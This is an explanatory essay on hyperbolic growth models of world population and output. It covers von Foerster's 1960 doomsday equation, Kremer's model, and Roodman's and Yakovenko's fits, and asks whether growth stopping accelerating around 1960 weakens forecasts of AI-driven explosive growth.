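# Does the end of hyperbolic growth around 1960 undermine forecasts that AI will accelerate economic growth?

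## What is hyperbolic growth, and why might human history have followed it?

Hyperbolic growth is growth whose rate rises with the size of the thing growing. A population that grows this way doubles faster after each doubling, and its curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Estimates of world population and economic output roughly follow such a curve for the ten thousand years before the middle of the twentieth century, but they have not followed it since about 1960. Researchers disagree about what this break implies, because some forecasts of very fast growth driven by artificial intelligence (AI) rely on the older pattern.

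The usual measure of the world economy is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, put it at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) and $74 trillion in 2019. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reported that annual growth in the same series first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He defined "explosive growth" as the next step in that sequence, GWP growth above 30% a year. At 30% a year, the world economy would double every two or three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years at 3% (Davidson's summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, 2021). *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a slightly stricter test, under which a year's output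 must exceed 130% of the highest level in any earlier year, so a quick recovery from a crash would not count.

Forecasters who rely on the long pattern reason that more output once fed more people, more people found more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. They expect growth to accelerate again, perhaps past 30% a year, if AI systems can do the work of human researchers, because output could then buy research effort directly. Critics object that the acceleration stopped around 1960 and that the decades since are a better guide to the future than rough estimates of the distant past. Defenders reply that it stopped because of the demographic transition, the shift from high to low death and birth rates. Richer societies began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people. They argue that AI workers would restore the feedback, since extra output could buy more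 of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a current version of this loop, in which more capable AI raises output, output pays for more computing power, and that computing power makes AI more capable still.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

One equation covers both kinds of growth:

growth rate = s × size^B

The growth rate here is the proportional increase per year, s is a constant that sets the pace, and B is the growth exponent. When B is 0, size^B equals 1 at any size, so the growth rate is constant. This is exponential growth, like that of a bank balance at fixed interest, and the doubling time, meaning the years a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, is constant too. When B is above 0, the growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger, and growth is hyperbolic. The growth rate doubles each time size doubles if B is 1, or each time size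 quadruples if B is 0.5. When B is negative, the growth rate falls as the quantity gets bigger.

For any B above 0, solving the equation gives

size at time t = [B × s × (t* − t)]^(−1/B)

where t* is the date at which the curve goes to infinity. As t approaches t*, the bracket shrinks towards zero and the size grows without limit. A handy rule follows: the time left before t* equals 1 divided by (B × the current growth rate). If B is 1 and a population is growing at 2% a year, the curve has 50 years to run. If B is 0.5, it has 100. A small positive exponent postpones the infinite date without removing it.

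Suppose that 100 million people were alive in year 1, that the population took 1,000 years to double, and that each later doubling took half as long as the one before. Doubling the population then doubles its growth rate, so B is 1. The table below shows this hypothetical sequence. Its last column gives the real-world population estimates that Kremer (1993) compiled in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, using the nearest date available.

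| Year | Population in the example | Years to the next doubling | Estimate of actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 1,000 | 170 million |
| 1001 | 200 million | 500 | 265 million |
| 1501 | 400 million | 250 | 425 million |
| 1751 | 800 million | 125 | 720 million |
| 1876 | 1.6 billion | 62 | 1.3 billion |
| 1938 | 3.2 billion | 31 | 2.2 billion |
| 1970 | 6.4 billion | 16 | 3.7 billion |

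The doubling times are 1,000 years, 500 years, 250 years, 125 years and so on. There are infinitely many of them, but they add up to only 2,000 years, so the population would double infinitely many times before the year 2001. If the doubling time had stayed at 1,000 years, the population would have reached only 400 million by then. The example uses round numbers and isn't fitted to data, yet it stays fairly close to population estimates for much of the past millennium.

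No real population can become infinite, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone who works with hyperbolic models expects growth to reach infinity. Ord instead judges a hyperbola by whether it describes some substantial stretch of the path better than equally simple alternatives do. A hyperbola can fit the start of a process that later levels off, as an exponential curve often does.

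Ord also points out that "superexponential" and "hyperbolic" are not synonyms, though many writers use them that way. They are equivalent within the equation above, because every positive B leads to infinity at a finite date. But if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of size, growth is faster than any exponential yet does not reach infinity in finite time. Ord adds that a feedback loop with a minimum completion time cannot produce an infinity at a finite date, however much each cycle adds. A loop that includes human reproduction has such a minimum, because children take years to grow up. Population therefore had to fall below the hyperbolic curve before the date when the curve reaches infinity, even if nothing about fertility had changed.

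### The doomsday equation of 1960

The best-known hyperbola in this literature comes from *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), written by three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that a species able to communicate might escape this, because its members can form coalitions until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition may play better. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people and estimated from the data how strongly it did so.

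The fitted growth exponent was about 1.01, almost the same as in the invented example. The formula raises the number of years left before doomsday to the power 0.99, then divides 179 billion by the result to get the world's population. It typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7%. The formula gives an infinite population at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The decimal corresponds to mid-November, and the paper's exact date for doomsday is Friday, 13 November.

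They also calculated how early someone could have predicted the date. Charlemagne, with the evidence he might have had, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This stability is part of the curve's appeal, although it makes the formula look a little better than it is, since Charlemagne had no estimates of world population to work with. Extended backwards, the formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not unreasonable, but it puts the lone first human some 200 billion years in the past, long before the universe existed.

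The paper was partly a joke and partly an argument for birth control. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve, and they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to keep average family size a little above two children. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) argues that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected some kind of limit to intervene.

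The date has now passed. Shortly before it, TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the actual population at about 8.3 billion. But Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, found that the formula stayed roughly right until the 1990s, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that the population in 1994 was slightly above the formula's prediction.

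That record can mislead, because population stayed above the curve for some three decades after its growth had stopped accelerating. By Kremer's figures, population grew 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula gives roughly 1.5% to 1.7%. Growth then slowed to about 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s, while the rate on the curve kept rising, reaching 2.7% by 1990. Population remained above the curve because fast postwar growth had already put it well ahead. In 1980 there were 4.45 billion people, compared with just under 4 billion under the formula.

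Other hyperbolic fits give dates other than 2026. *The World Population Singularity* fits a similar curve to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 1950 and arrives at 2100, though the fit is poorer before 4000 BCE. Roodman's later model, fitted to GWP, has a median date of 2047. Growth economists care more about the curve's shape than its end point, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes the same shape for population and output, with growth rates rising roughly in line with size. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) observes that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

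### Kremer's explanation

Von Foerster and colleagues had a formula and a loose explanation based on cooperation. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism, building on earlier work by the demographer Ronald Lee. Kremer's simple model combines an old idea about food with a newer one about knowledge.

It begins with production. Output (Y) depends on the level of technology (A), the number of people (P) and the amount of land. Land is fixed, so it drops out of the equation:

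Y = A × P^α

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, because twice as many people on the same land produce less than twice as much. Dividing by P gives income per person:

income per person = A ÷ P^(1 − α)

Better technology raises income per person, and a larger population lowers it. Technology here means knowledge of how to get more output from the same inputs. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity (TFP), the output per combined unit of labour and capital.

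The old idea is Malthus's. When income is above the level at which population holds steady (subsistence, for short), population grows; when income is below it, population shrinks. An improvement in farming makes people better off only until their numbers have risen enough to bring income back down. In the simple model this happens at once, so income never moves and P^(1 − α) must keep pace with A. It follows that

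growth rate of P = growth rate of A ÷ (1 − α)

If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3% more people at the same standard of living.

The newer idea concerns where technology comes from. A plough or a field can serve only so many people at a time, but everyone can use the same idea at once, and it costs no more to invent for a billion users than for a thousand. Economists call ideas "nonrival" for this reason. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and all of them benefit from every one:

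growth rate of A = g × P

where g stands for research productivity per person. Putting this into the previous equation gives the central result:

growth rate of P = [g ÷ (1 − α)] × P

The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1 and s equal to g ÷ (1 − α). This result requires both that more people produce more ideas and that more output leads to more people. If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population, Malthus's mechanism alone would give exponential growth. If extra output did not increase the population, new ideas would make people richer without adding more inventors.

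In the model, growth depends on the number of people whose ideas can reach one another, so it does not imply that populous countries should be rich. Kremer's example was Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but used technologies invented all over the world. Over thousands of years, even ideas that spread slowly could travel far, so the number of people sharing ideas was close to the population of whole continents.

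### When ideas get harder to find

The assumption that the growth rate of technology is proportional to population is a strong one. The economist Charles Jones pointed out that it sits badly with the postwar period, when population rose a great deal and TFP growth stayed level or fell. Kremer therefore adopted a more general equation for research, which in simplified notation reads

dA/dt = a × P^b × A^c

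The left side is the absolute amount by which technology improves in a year, and a is a constant. The exponent b measures how much research output rises with the number of people. A value below 1 means that researchers duplicate one another's work, and a value above 1 means that they gain from contact and specialisation. The exponent c measures how existing technology affects the search for new technology. If c is 1, a given number of people achieves the same percentage improvement every year. If c is below 1, each 1% improvement takes more effort than the last. Many later papers write c as 1 − β, where β measures diminishing returns to research, or how quickly ideas get harder to find.

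Combining this equation with Malthus's mechanism gives the growth exponent for population:

B = b − (1 − α) × (1 − c)

B falls as ideas get harder to find, but it need not fall to zero. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each invention adds a fixed absolute amount to technology, so that c is 0, and let b be 1 and α two-thirds. B is then two-thirds, and growth is still hyperbolic. Kremer calculated that if capital also enters production and land's share is only a tenth, the exponent is 0.9. As long as population grows along with ideas, growth can keep accelerating despite quite severe diminishing returns.

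A value of B near 1 does not by itself show that people drive technology. B is also 1 if b is 0, so that population has no effect on research, and c is 4. Technology then drives its own growth, and population grows as a result. Kremer used modern data to rule this out. If c were 4, a doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high, but technology had roughly doubled since the war without any such increase. If c cannot exceed 1, then b must be about 1 or more for the formula to match history. This reasoning holds only if c has not changed much over time. Kremer admitted that c might have been about 4 until recently and then dropped, but he thought this less plausible than a model in which research requires people.

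Kremer assumed that TFP grew 2% a year and population 1% a year in the modern period, and that the exponent was 1 in the long Malthusian period. With α at two-thirds, b = 1.2 and c = 0.4 fit both periods.

### Tests against population history

If the simple model is right, a plot of the population growth rate against population should form a straight line through zero. Kremer fitted a line to data from 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990, using figures drawn mainly from a historical atlas and, for the earliest dates, from archaeology. Each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual growth, with a standard error of 0.03. The intercept was indistinguishable from zero. Population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

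That last figure depends heavily on the twentieth century, when both numbers were far larger than before. When Kremer gave more weight to the longer periods, the share fell to 62%, while the coefficient barely changed. Leaving out the data from before 200 BCE also made little difference, and three other sets of population estimates gave coefficients between 0.50 and 0.82. When Kremer estimated the exponent instead of fixing it at 1, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether the data ran past 1960. He advised treating these values with caution.

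Kremer's long averages suggest that the relationship does not come entirely from the industrial revolution, because population growth was already accelerating before it. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from then until year 1, and by 0.073% a year from year 1 to 1600. The pattern is much less regular over shorter spans. In the unweighted data, the link loses statistical significance after the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, and again between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty coincided.

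When Kremer weighted longer periods more heavily in the same regressions, he found little statistical evidence that the relationship had changed by 1970. Without the weights, he did find the 1960s break. Only two observations came after 1960, so neither result could have been strong evidence in 1993.

Kremer's most original test used geography. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and almost ended contact between them. If these regions started with similar technology and with populations in proportion to their land, the larger ones would then have had more inventors and should have been further ahead when Europeans renewed contact around 1500. The table compares estimated population densities around 1500 with those Kremer's model gives when fitted to the Old World.

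| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.001 | 0 | not given |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities, farming and calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and the ability to make fire, and had lost the art of making bone tools. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this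 order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

The ranking is suggestive, but it covers only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for domestication than Australia, which alone might explain why Australians did not take up farming. The model also matches the order of the regions better than their actual population densities. It gives the Americas about a sixth of their estimated density, and matching the Old World requires a value of g ÷ (1 − α) about six times the one in Kremer's regressions. Kremer attributed part of the gap to uncertain starting populations and differences in land, and acknowledged that the simple equations might also be wrong. The comparison is still evidence against the view that technology advanced independently of population, but it is much weaker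 evidence for any particular growth exponent.

### Falling fertility at high incomes

In the simple model, population responds to income instantly. Kremer drops this assumption in his fuller version, because people can have only so many children. Population growth there first rises with income, as better-fed families lose fewer children, and then falls at high incomes. Kremer cited several possible reasons for the fall, including the higher value of parents' time when wages are high and the longer education of children.

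These changes bring the acceleration to an end. While technology improves slowly, a small rise in income above subsistence makes population grow fast enough to keep up. As the number of inventors grows, technology improves faster, and population has to grow faster to hold income down. Eventually population would have to grow faster than it does at any income. Technology then outpaces population, and income per person climbs. Once income is high enough, families have fewer children and population growth declines. Kremer stressed that rising income and falling fertility cause this slowdown, not the overcrowding and environmental collapse that people often associate with runaway population.

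Defenders of the AI forecasts can therefore point out that the best-known model of the acceleration already accounts for its end. This argument has some support, since there is independent evidence for the model's link between income and fertility, including surveys of empirical studies that Kremer cited. The model's account of the slowdown is less convincing as a successful prediction, because Kremer was writing some three decades after the growth rate of world population had peaked and built the model to fit a slowdown that was already visible.

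How technology grows afterwards depends on c. If c equals 1, its growth rate keeps rising as long as population grows, even slowly. If c is below 1, technology may keep accelerating for a while because of past population growth, but its growth rate then settles at b × n ÷ (1 − c), where n is the growth rate of population. Economists call models with this property semi-endogenous. In them, research produces growth, but steady growth requires ever more research effort. With Kremer's values of b = 1.2 and c = 0.4, population growth of 1% a year sustains technological growth of 2% a year. If population stops growing, technological growth eventually fades to zero unless something else increases the research effort.

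## When did growth stop accelerating, and in which measures?

World population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s, and growth in world output peaked in the boom that ended around 1973. Output per person in the United States has grown at roughly the same rate since about 1880. Writers who date the end of acceleration to 1880, 1960 or the 1970s are therefore mostly measuring different quantities.

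The table shows average annual growth in per cent. Figures up to 1998 come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. The last row combines Roodman's finding that GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019 with United Nations population estimates and US national accounts.

| Period | World population | World output | World output per person | US output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
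| 1870–1913 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 1950–1973 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 1973–1998 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2000–2019 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Averages over long periods hide shorter-term changes in growth. In the series Davidson used, world output growth first passed 3% shortly after 1900, but two world wars and the Depression pulled the average for 1913–1950 well below that.

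### World population

Roodman puts the peak of population growth at 2.1% a year in 1968. More recent UN estimates, from Statistics Times' *world population* (2025), put it at 2.28% in 1963. Growth had slowed to about 1.2% by the start of the 2000s and to 0.8% in the year to October 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. Population would double in 33 years at the 1968 rate, but would take more than 80 years at today's rate.

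The number of people added each year has changed much less, from about 75 million in 1968 to 69 million in the year to October 2025. Since the 1960s, population growth has been closer to linear than exponential, let alone hyperbolic.

The end date of von Foerster's curve passed on 13 November 2026. The date was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026) that choosing it was a joke. On such a curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before the end date. Shendruk calculated that population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The next table compares the formula with UN mid-year estimates. The 2026 estimate comes from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

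| Year | Von Foerster's formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2026 | 475 billion | 8.3 billion |

The formula is wrong even allowing for the paper's margin of error of 5.5 years either way. If the end date moves to 2032 and the rest of the formula stays the same, it still gives about 31 billion people for the middle of 2026. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects that population will peak at 10.6 billion in 2092, and the UN figures show a decline beginning in the 2080s.

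### Yakovenko's refit

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, recently fitted the whole record again, from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that no single hyperbola describes it. Until about 3000 BCE, growth was close to exponential, at some 0.036% a year, which doubles a population in roughly 1,900 years. From then until about 1700, this equation fits well:

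growth rate = (1 ÷ 2,800) × (1 + population ÷ 390 million)

While population is far below 390 million, the second bracket stays close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Once population is far above 390 million, the growth rate is nearly proportional to population, as in Kremer's model. This curve reaches infinity in 3130. Around 1693, population switched to a much steeper curve of the same form, with 593 in place of 2,800 and 443 million in place of 390 million. The number of people added each year roughly quadrupled at the switch, and the new curve reaches infinity in 2030. Yakovenko calls only the growth after 1700 "hyperbolic", although the earlier curve also reaches infinity at a finite date.

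To show when hyperbolic growth ended, Yakovenko prefers to plot 1 divided by population against time. If B is 1, the plot is a straight line that falls to zero on the date when population would become infinite. Yakovenko finds that the data leave the line after 2000, about three decades after the growth rate peaked. Part of the delay is the same lag that kept population above von Foerster's curve until the 1990s, and part arises because the plot squeezes large populations together near zero. The fitted hyperbola gives 3.5 billion people in 1960, when there were 3.0 billion. By 2000 it was already more than a third too high, at 8.5 billion compared with an actual 6.2 billion.

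The data don't firmly fix the date at which the fitted curve becomes infinite either. Yakovenko cites an earlier study by Johansen and Sornette, who tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000. Population varied inversely with the time remaining raised to the power 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively, all close to the power of 1 that gives a simple hyperbola. Yakovenko chooses 2030 because the later dates don't work with the formula he uses for the slowdown since 2000.

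That formula predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, rather than becoming infinite, and then fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. This already looks wrong, because it implies population growth of about 0.3% in 2026, compared with a UN-based estimate of 0.83%. The UN figure for total population also passed 8.23 billion in 2025, although the World Bank series that Yakovenko used is slightly lower. The refit is more useful for describing the acceleration than for forecasting what follows it.

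### World output

World output kept accelerating a little longer than population. Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, places the end of both trends in the 1970s. From year 1 to 1973, Maddison's figures for world output closely follow a curve on which output is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the time left before the curve reaches infinity. The growth exponent B is 0.5 for output, compared with 1 for population. Korotayev explains the difference with a model in which output per person above subsistence rises in proportion to population. Since total output is population multiplied by output per person, most of it eventually rises with the square of population.

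The curve reaches infinity on 23 July 2005. For 2000 it gives about $560 trillion, in 1990 dollars, compared with $37 trillion in Roodman's series. Roodman's median date of 2047 is based on data up to 2019. The two methods differ, but one would expect a later date once growth has stopped accelerating. While the growth rate stays constant, the time left on the fitted hyperbola also stays constant, so the date at which it reaches infinity moves a year later every year.

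Roodman also tested when output departed from its earlier pattern. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths up to that date, and checked where actual GWP fell among them. GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than on at least 90% of the simulated paths, while the four observations since 1990 were all low. The test shows a clear shortfall only from around 1990, well after the growth rate peaked, because it compares the level of output with what past growth would suggest.

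The latest figures do not show growth accelerating again. The International Monetary Fund estimated world growth at about 3.3% in 2024. Like the figures in the table, this estimate values goods at comparable prices across countries, which gives fast-growing poorer economies more weight than market exchange rates would.

### How catch-up growth affects the world figures

A poor country can grow very fast by adopting methods that richer countries already use. World output then accelerates even if the pace of invention has not changed. Suppose that rich countries grow at 2% a year, poorer ones grow at 6%, and each group produces half of world output. The world economy grows at 4% at first. After 20 years the poorer group produces about two-thirds of world output, and world growth has risen to 4.7%, although neither group has accelerated. When the poorer group catches up and slows down, world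 growth falls back towards 2%.

Catch-up growth has raised world growth twice in the past 80 years. Between 1950 and 1973, output per person grew by about 4% a year in western Europe and 8% in Japan, compared with 2.5% in the United States. Both were rebuilding and closed much of their gap with the United States, and this recovery partly caused the peak in world growth. After 2000, China and other developing countries raised world growth again. World output per person grew about twice as fast in 2000–2019 as in 1973–1998, while growth in US output per person fell from 2.0% to 1.2%. Catch-up growth therefore made the acceleration before 1973 look stronger than it was in the leading economies, and it has since hidden some of their slowdown. Roodman makes the related point that the room for catch-up is limited.

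### The richest economies

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes US growth per person as stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. At that rate output per person doubles every 35 years and grows almost twentyfold in 150, but the growth is exponential rather than hyperbolic because the rate stays constant. US growth per person rose from 1.3% a year in the middle of the nineteenth century to 1.8% in the decades before the First World War, and it has not been far above that since, except during the postwar boom. Growth in total US output slowed from about 3.9% a year in 1870–1913 to 3.0% in 1973–1998, mainly because population growth fell.

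This is the case for dating the break to about 1880, but it relies on growth in output per person, which became a reasonable measure of progress only after Malthus's mechanism stopped holding. Until then, the long historical acceleration appeared in population and total output. For the recent period, the leading economies are a better guide than the world total to how fast new technology arrives, because they have few existing methods left to copy. But they also use ideas from abroad, so their steady growth doesn't show that any one country's research sustained it.

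The steady 2% also hides a slowdown in productivity growth. In US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for nonfarm businesses, output per hour rose about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995. Growth sped up to nearly 3% a year for the next decade, as computers and the internet spread, then fell back to about 1.5% until 2019. From 2019 to 2024 it was a little under 2% a year, faster than in the 2010s but still slower than from 1947 to 1973.

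Total factor productivity slowed more sharply than output per hour. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's series, it grew about 2% a year before 1973 and about 0.5% a year in the two decades after. Growth in output per person slowed less because a growing share of Americans, especially women, took paid work, which raised hours worked per person. That increase could not continue indefinitely, and US output per person has grown more slowly since 2000.

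### Alexander's doubling-time graph

Much of the recent discussion says growth stopped accelerating around 1960, a date that owes a good deal to a graph the writer Scott Alexander published in 2019. The graph plots the time the world economy took to double against the number of years before 2020, with both axes logarithmic. For thousands of years the points fall along a nearly straight line towards a doubling time of zero in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 doubling times stop shrinking and the points leave the line. Alexander found a similar but much rougher pattern for Britain, where the trend ended around 1900.

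One reader objected that measuring time back from 2020 largely determines how the graph looks near its end. When the reader redrew it with time measured back from 2050 and from 2100, the last points bunched so closely that a straight line passed near them.

The arithmetic supports the objection. On a hyperbola, doubling time is proportional to the time left before the date when the curve reaches infinity. If that date is 2020, 60 years remained in 1960 and 10 in 2010, so the doubling time should have fallen to a sixth. If the date is 2100, the remaining time fell from 140 years to 90, so the doubling time should have fallen by only about a third. A doubling time that stayed near 20 years is therefore a dramatic break from the curve ending in 2020 but a modest one from the curve ending in 2100. The reader also noted that Alexander had left out some available estimates, including those for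 around year 1 and the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, as well as periods when output shrank.

Alexander replied with a graph by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, that plots doubling times against the size of world output instead of time, which removes the need to choose an end date. On logarithmic axes, hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line with a slope of −B. Christiano's graph shows the same long decline in doubling times and the same break. Using output instead of time resolves the complaint about the axis, but not the one about missing data.

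Maddison's and Roodman's figures allow a rough check. World output rose from about $16 trillion in 1973 to $74 trillion in 2019, or 4.6 times. With B at 0.5, as in Korotayev's fit, growth should have risen from 4.9% a year to more than 10%. Even with B at 0.1, it should have reached 5.7%, but it averaged 3.7% in 2000–2019.

The break looks especially sharp when measured from the postwar boom, but it also appears when measured from an earlier start. World output grew by 2.1% a year in 1870–1913. In 2000–2019 it was typically about 30 times as large, which should have raised growth to between 11% and 12% with B at 0.5. Growth actually rose to 3.7%, which corresponds to a B of less than 0.2, and some of that rise came from poorer countries catching up.

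## How strongly do sixty years without acceleration count against the trend?

The decades in which growth did not accelerate are the best-measured part of the record. National accounts cover most of the world economy since 1950, whereas most figures for output before 1800 are population estimates multiplied by an income close to subsistence. The data that don't fit the trend are therefore more reliable than much of the evidence for it.

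The mismatch with the hyperbolic trend is also large. World output has doubled about three times since 1960, and each doubling should have raised the growth rate if growth were hyperbolic. The leading economies stopped accelerating even earlier. A trend that fails in its most recent and best-recorded period is normally a poor guide to what comes next. The long-range economic forecasts that Davidson reviewed use only data from after 1900.

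How much this objection should count depends on how far growth could stray from the trend by chance. A smooth curve can't be used to judge this, because every real series departs from it somewhere.

### A hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a model that allows for chance. Put informally, it adds two terms to the hyperbolic equation:

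growth rate = s × size^B + δ + random shock

Size here means GWP. The constant δ covers influences that do not depend on size, such as equipment wearing out. The shock changes at every instant and can be positive or negative. Because size affects later growth, shocks have lasting effects. A plague that cuts output also slows later growth, and an early invention makes later ones come sooner.

Earlier statistical work, including Kremer's, attached a separate random error to the growth rate in each interval. That method ignores how shocks within an interval build on one another, which matters when the intervals are long and uneven. The first interval in Roodman's series is 5,000 years long and the last is nine. He used methods from financial mathematics that let shocks accumulate continuously over an interval of any length.

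Fitting the model to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019 gave a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This is about half of Kremer's exponent for population and close to Korotayev's 0.5 for output. In simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE, the date when output becomes infinite varies widely. Of the first 20 that Roodman ran, one reached infinite output by 3000 BCE, and others had not done so by 5000 CE. The median date was 1527. Simulations that start from actual output in 2019 have a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Under the fitted model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

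That last number is not a realistic probability, because the calculation assumes that the equation has the right form and allows only for random shocks and errors in estimating its constants. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it made almost no difference. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of growth suggest, and that it could shrink drastically as well as grow. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed.

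### How unlikely the recent figures are under the model

Actual GWP mostly lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the paths simulated from 10,000 BCE. This result is weaker than it sounds, because Roodman fitted the constants to this one history and the simulated paths spread very widely.

His date-by-date test, described earlier, is harder to pass. Output in 1820 was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. A result at least that far from the middle, in either direction, should occur about one time in ten. The recent figures are less extreme. Davidson reports that output was between the 40th and 50th percentiles in 1980, and between the 20th and 30th in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019.

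None of these results is unusual alone, but under the model they should be independent, so four low results in a row are less likely. If each is treated as falling at the 25th percentile, a standard method of pooling them gives about a 9% chance of an overall shortfall at least this large. Calculating the chance that all four fall below the 30th percentile gives a lower figure, just under 1% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but this exaggerates the evidence because the cut-off was chosen after seeing the results. The recent record is therefore moderate evidence against the model, and the nineteenth-century surge is also evidence against it.

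The test is lenient in one way, because it restarts from actual output at every date. The simulation for 2019 begins in 2010, so its errors can accumulate for only nine years, and slow growth before 2010 does not count against it again.

Roodman's model fits the leading economies less well than it fits the world total. He also applied it to output per person in France, as a stand-in for countries with the most advanced technology. According to Davidson, every French observation after 1870 fell below the model's median, and most were between the 20th and 35th percentiles.

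### What three doublings should have done

With B at 0.55, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Three doublings multiply it by about 3.1, which raises growth from 5% a year to nearly 16%. The table compares a smooth curve that starts at 5% in 1960 and ignores random shocks with approximate dates and growth rates from the world figures given earlier.

| Doublings of world output since 1960 | Growth on the curve | Date on the curve | Actual date | Actual growth |
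|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 1960 | 1960 | 4.9% (1950–1973) |
| 1 | 7.3% | 1972 | about 1975 | 3.0% (1973–1998) |
| 2 | 10.7% | 1979 | about 1998 | 3.7% (2000–2019) |
| 3 | 15.7% | 1985 | about 2017 | 3.3% (2024) |

On this curve, the third doubling comes in 1985 and output becomes infinite in 1996. The actual world economy completed the same three doublings in about 2017, and it was then growing at less than a quarter of the rate the curve gives for that level of output.

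The choice of starting point makes the failure look worse than it does in Roodman's model. A smooth curve that has the same exponent and reaches infinity in 2047 grows only about 2% in 1960, rising to 6.5% in 2019. Growth in the 1960s was more than twice as fast as this curve implies, and recent growth has been roughly half as fast. Postwar recovery explains part of the excess in the 1960s. But this milder comparison is not an independent test, because the 2047 date was estimated from data that include the slow decades since 1973.

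### Counting by doublings or by years

The years since 1960 make up about 0.5% of the 12,000 years in Roodman's series but contain about a fifth of its growth, measured in doublings. World output doubled about 15 and a half times between 10,000 BCE and 2019, and three of those doublings came after 1960.

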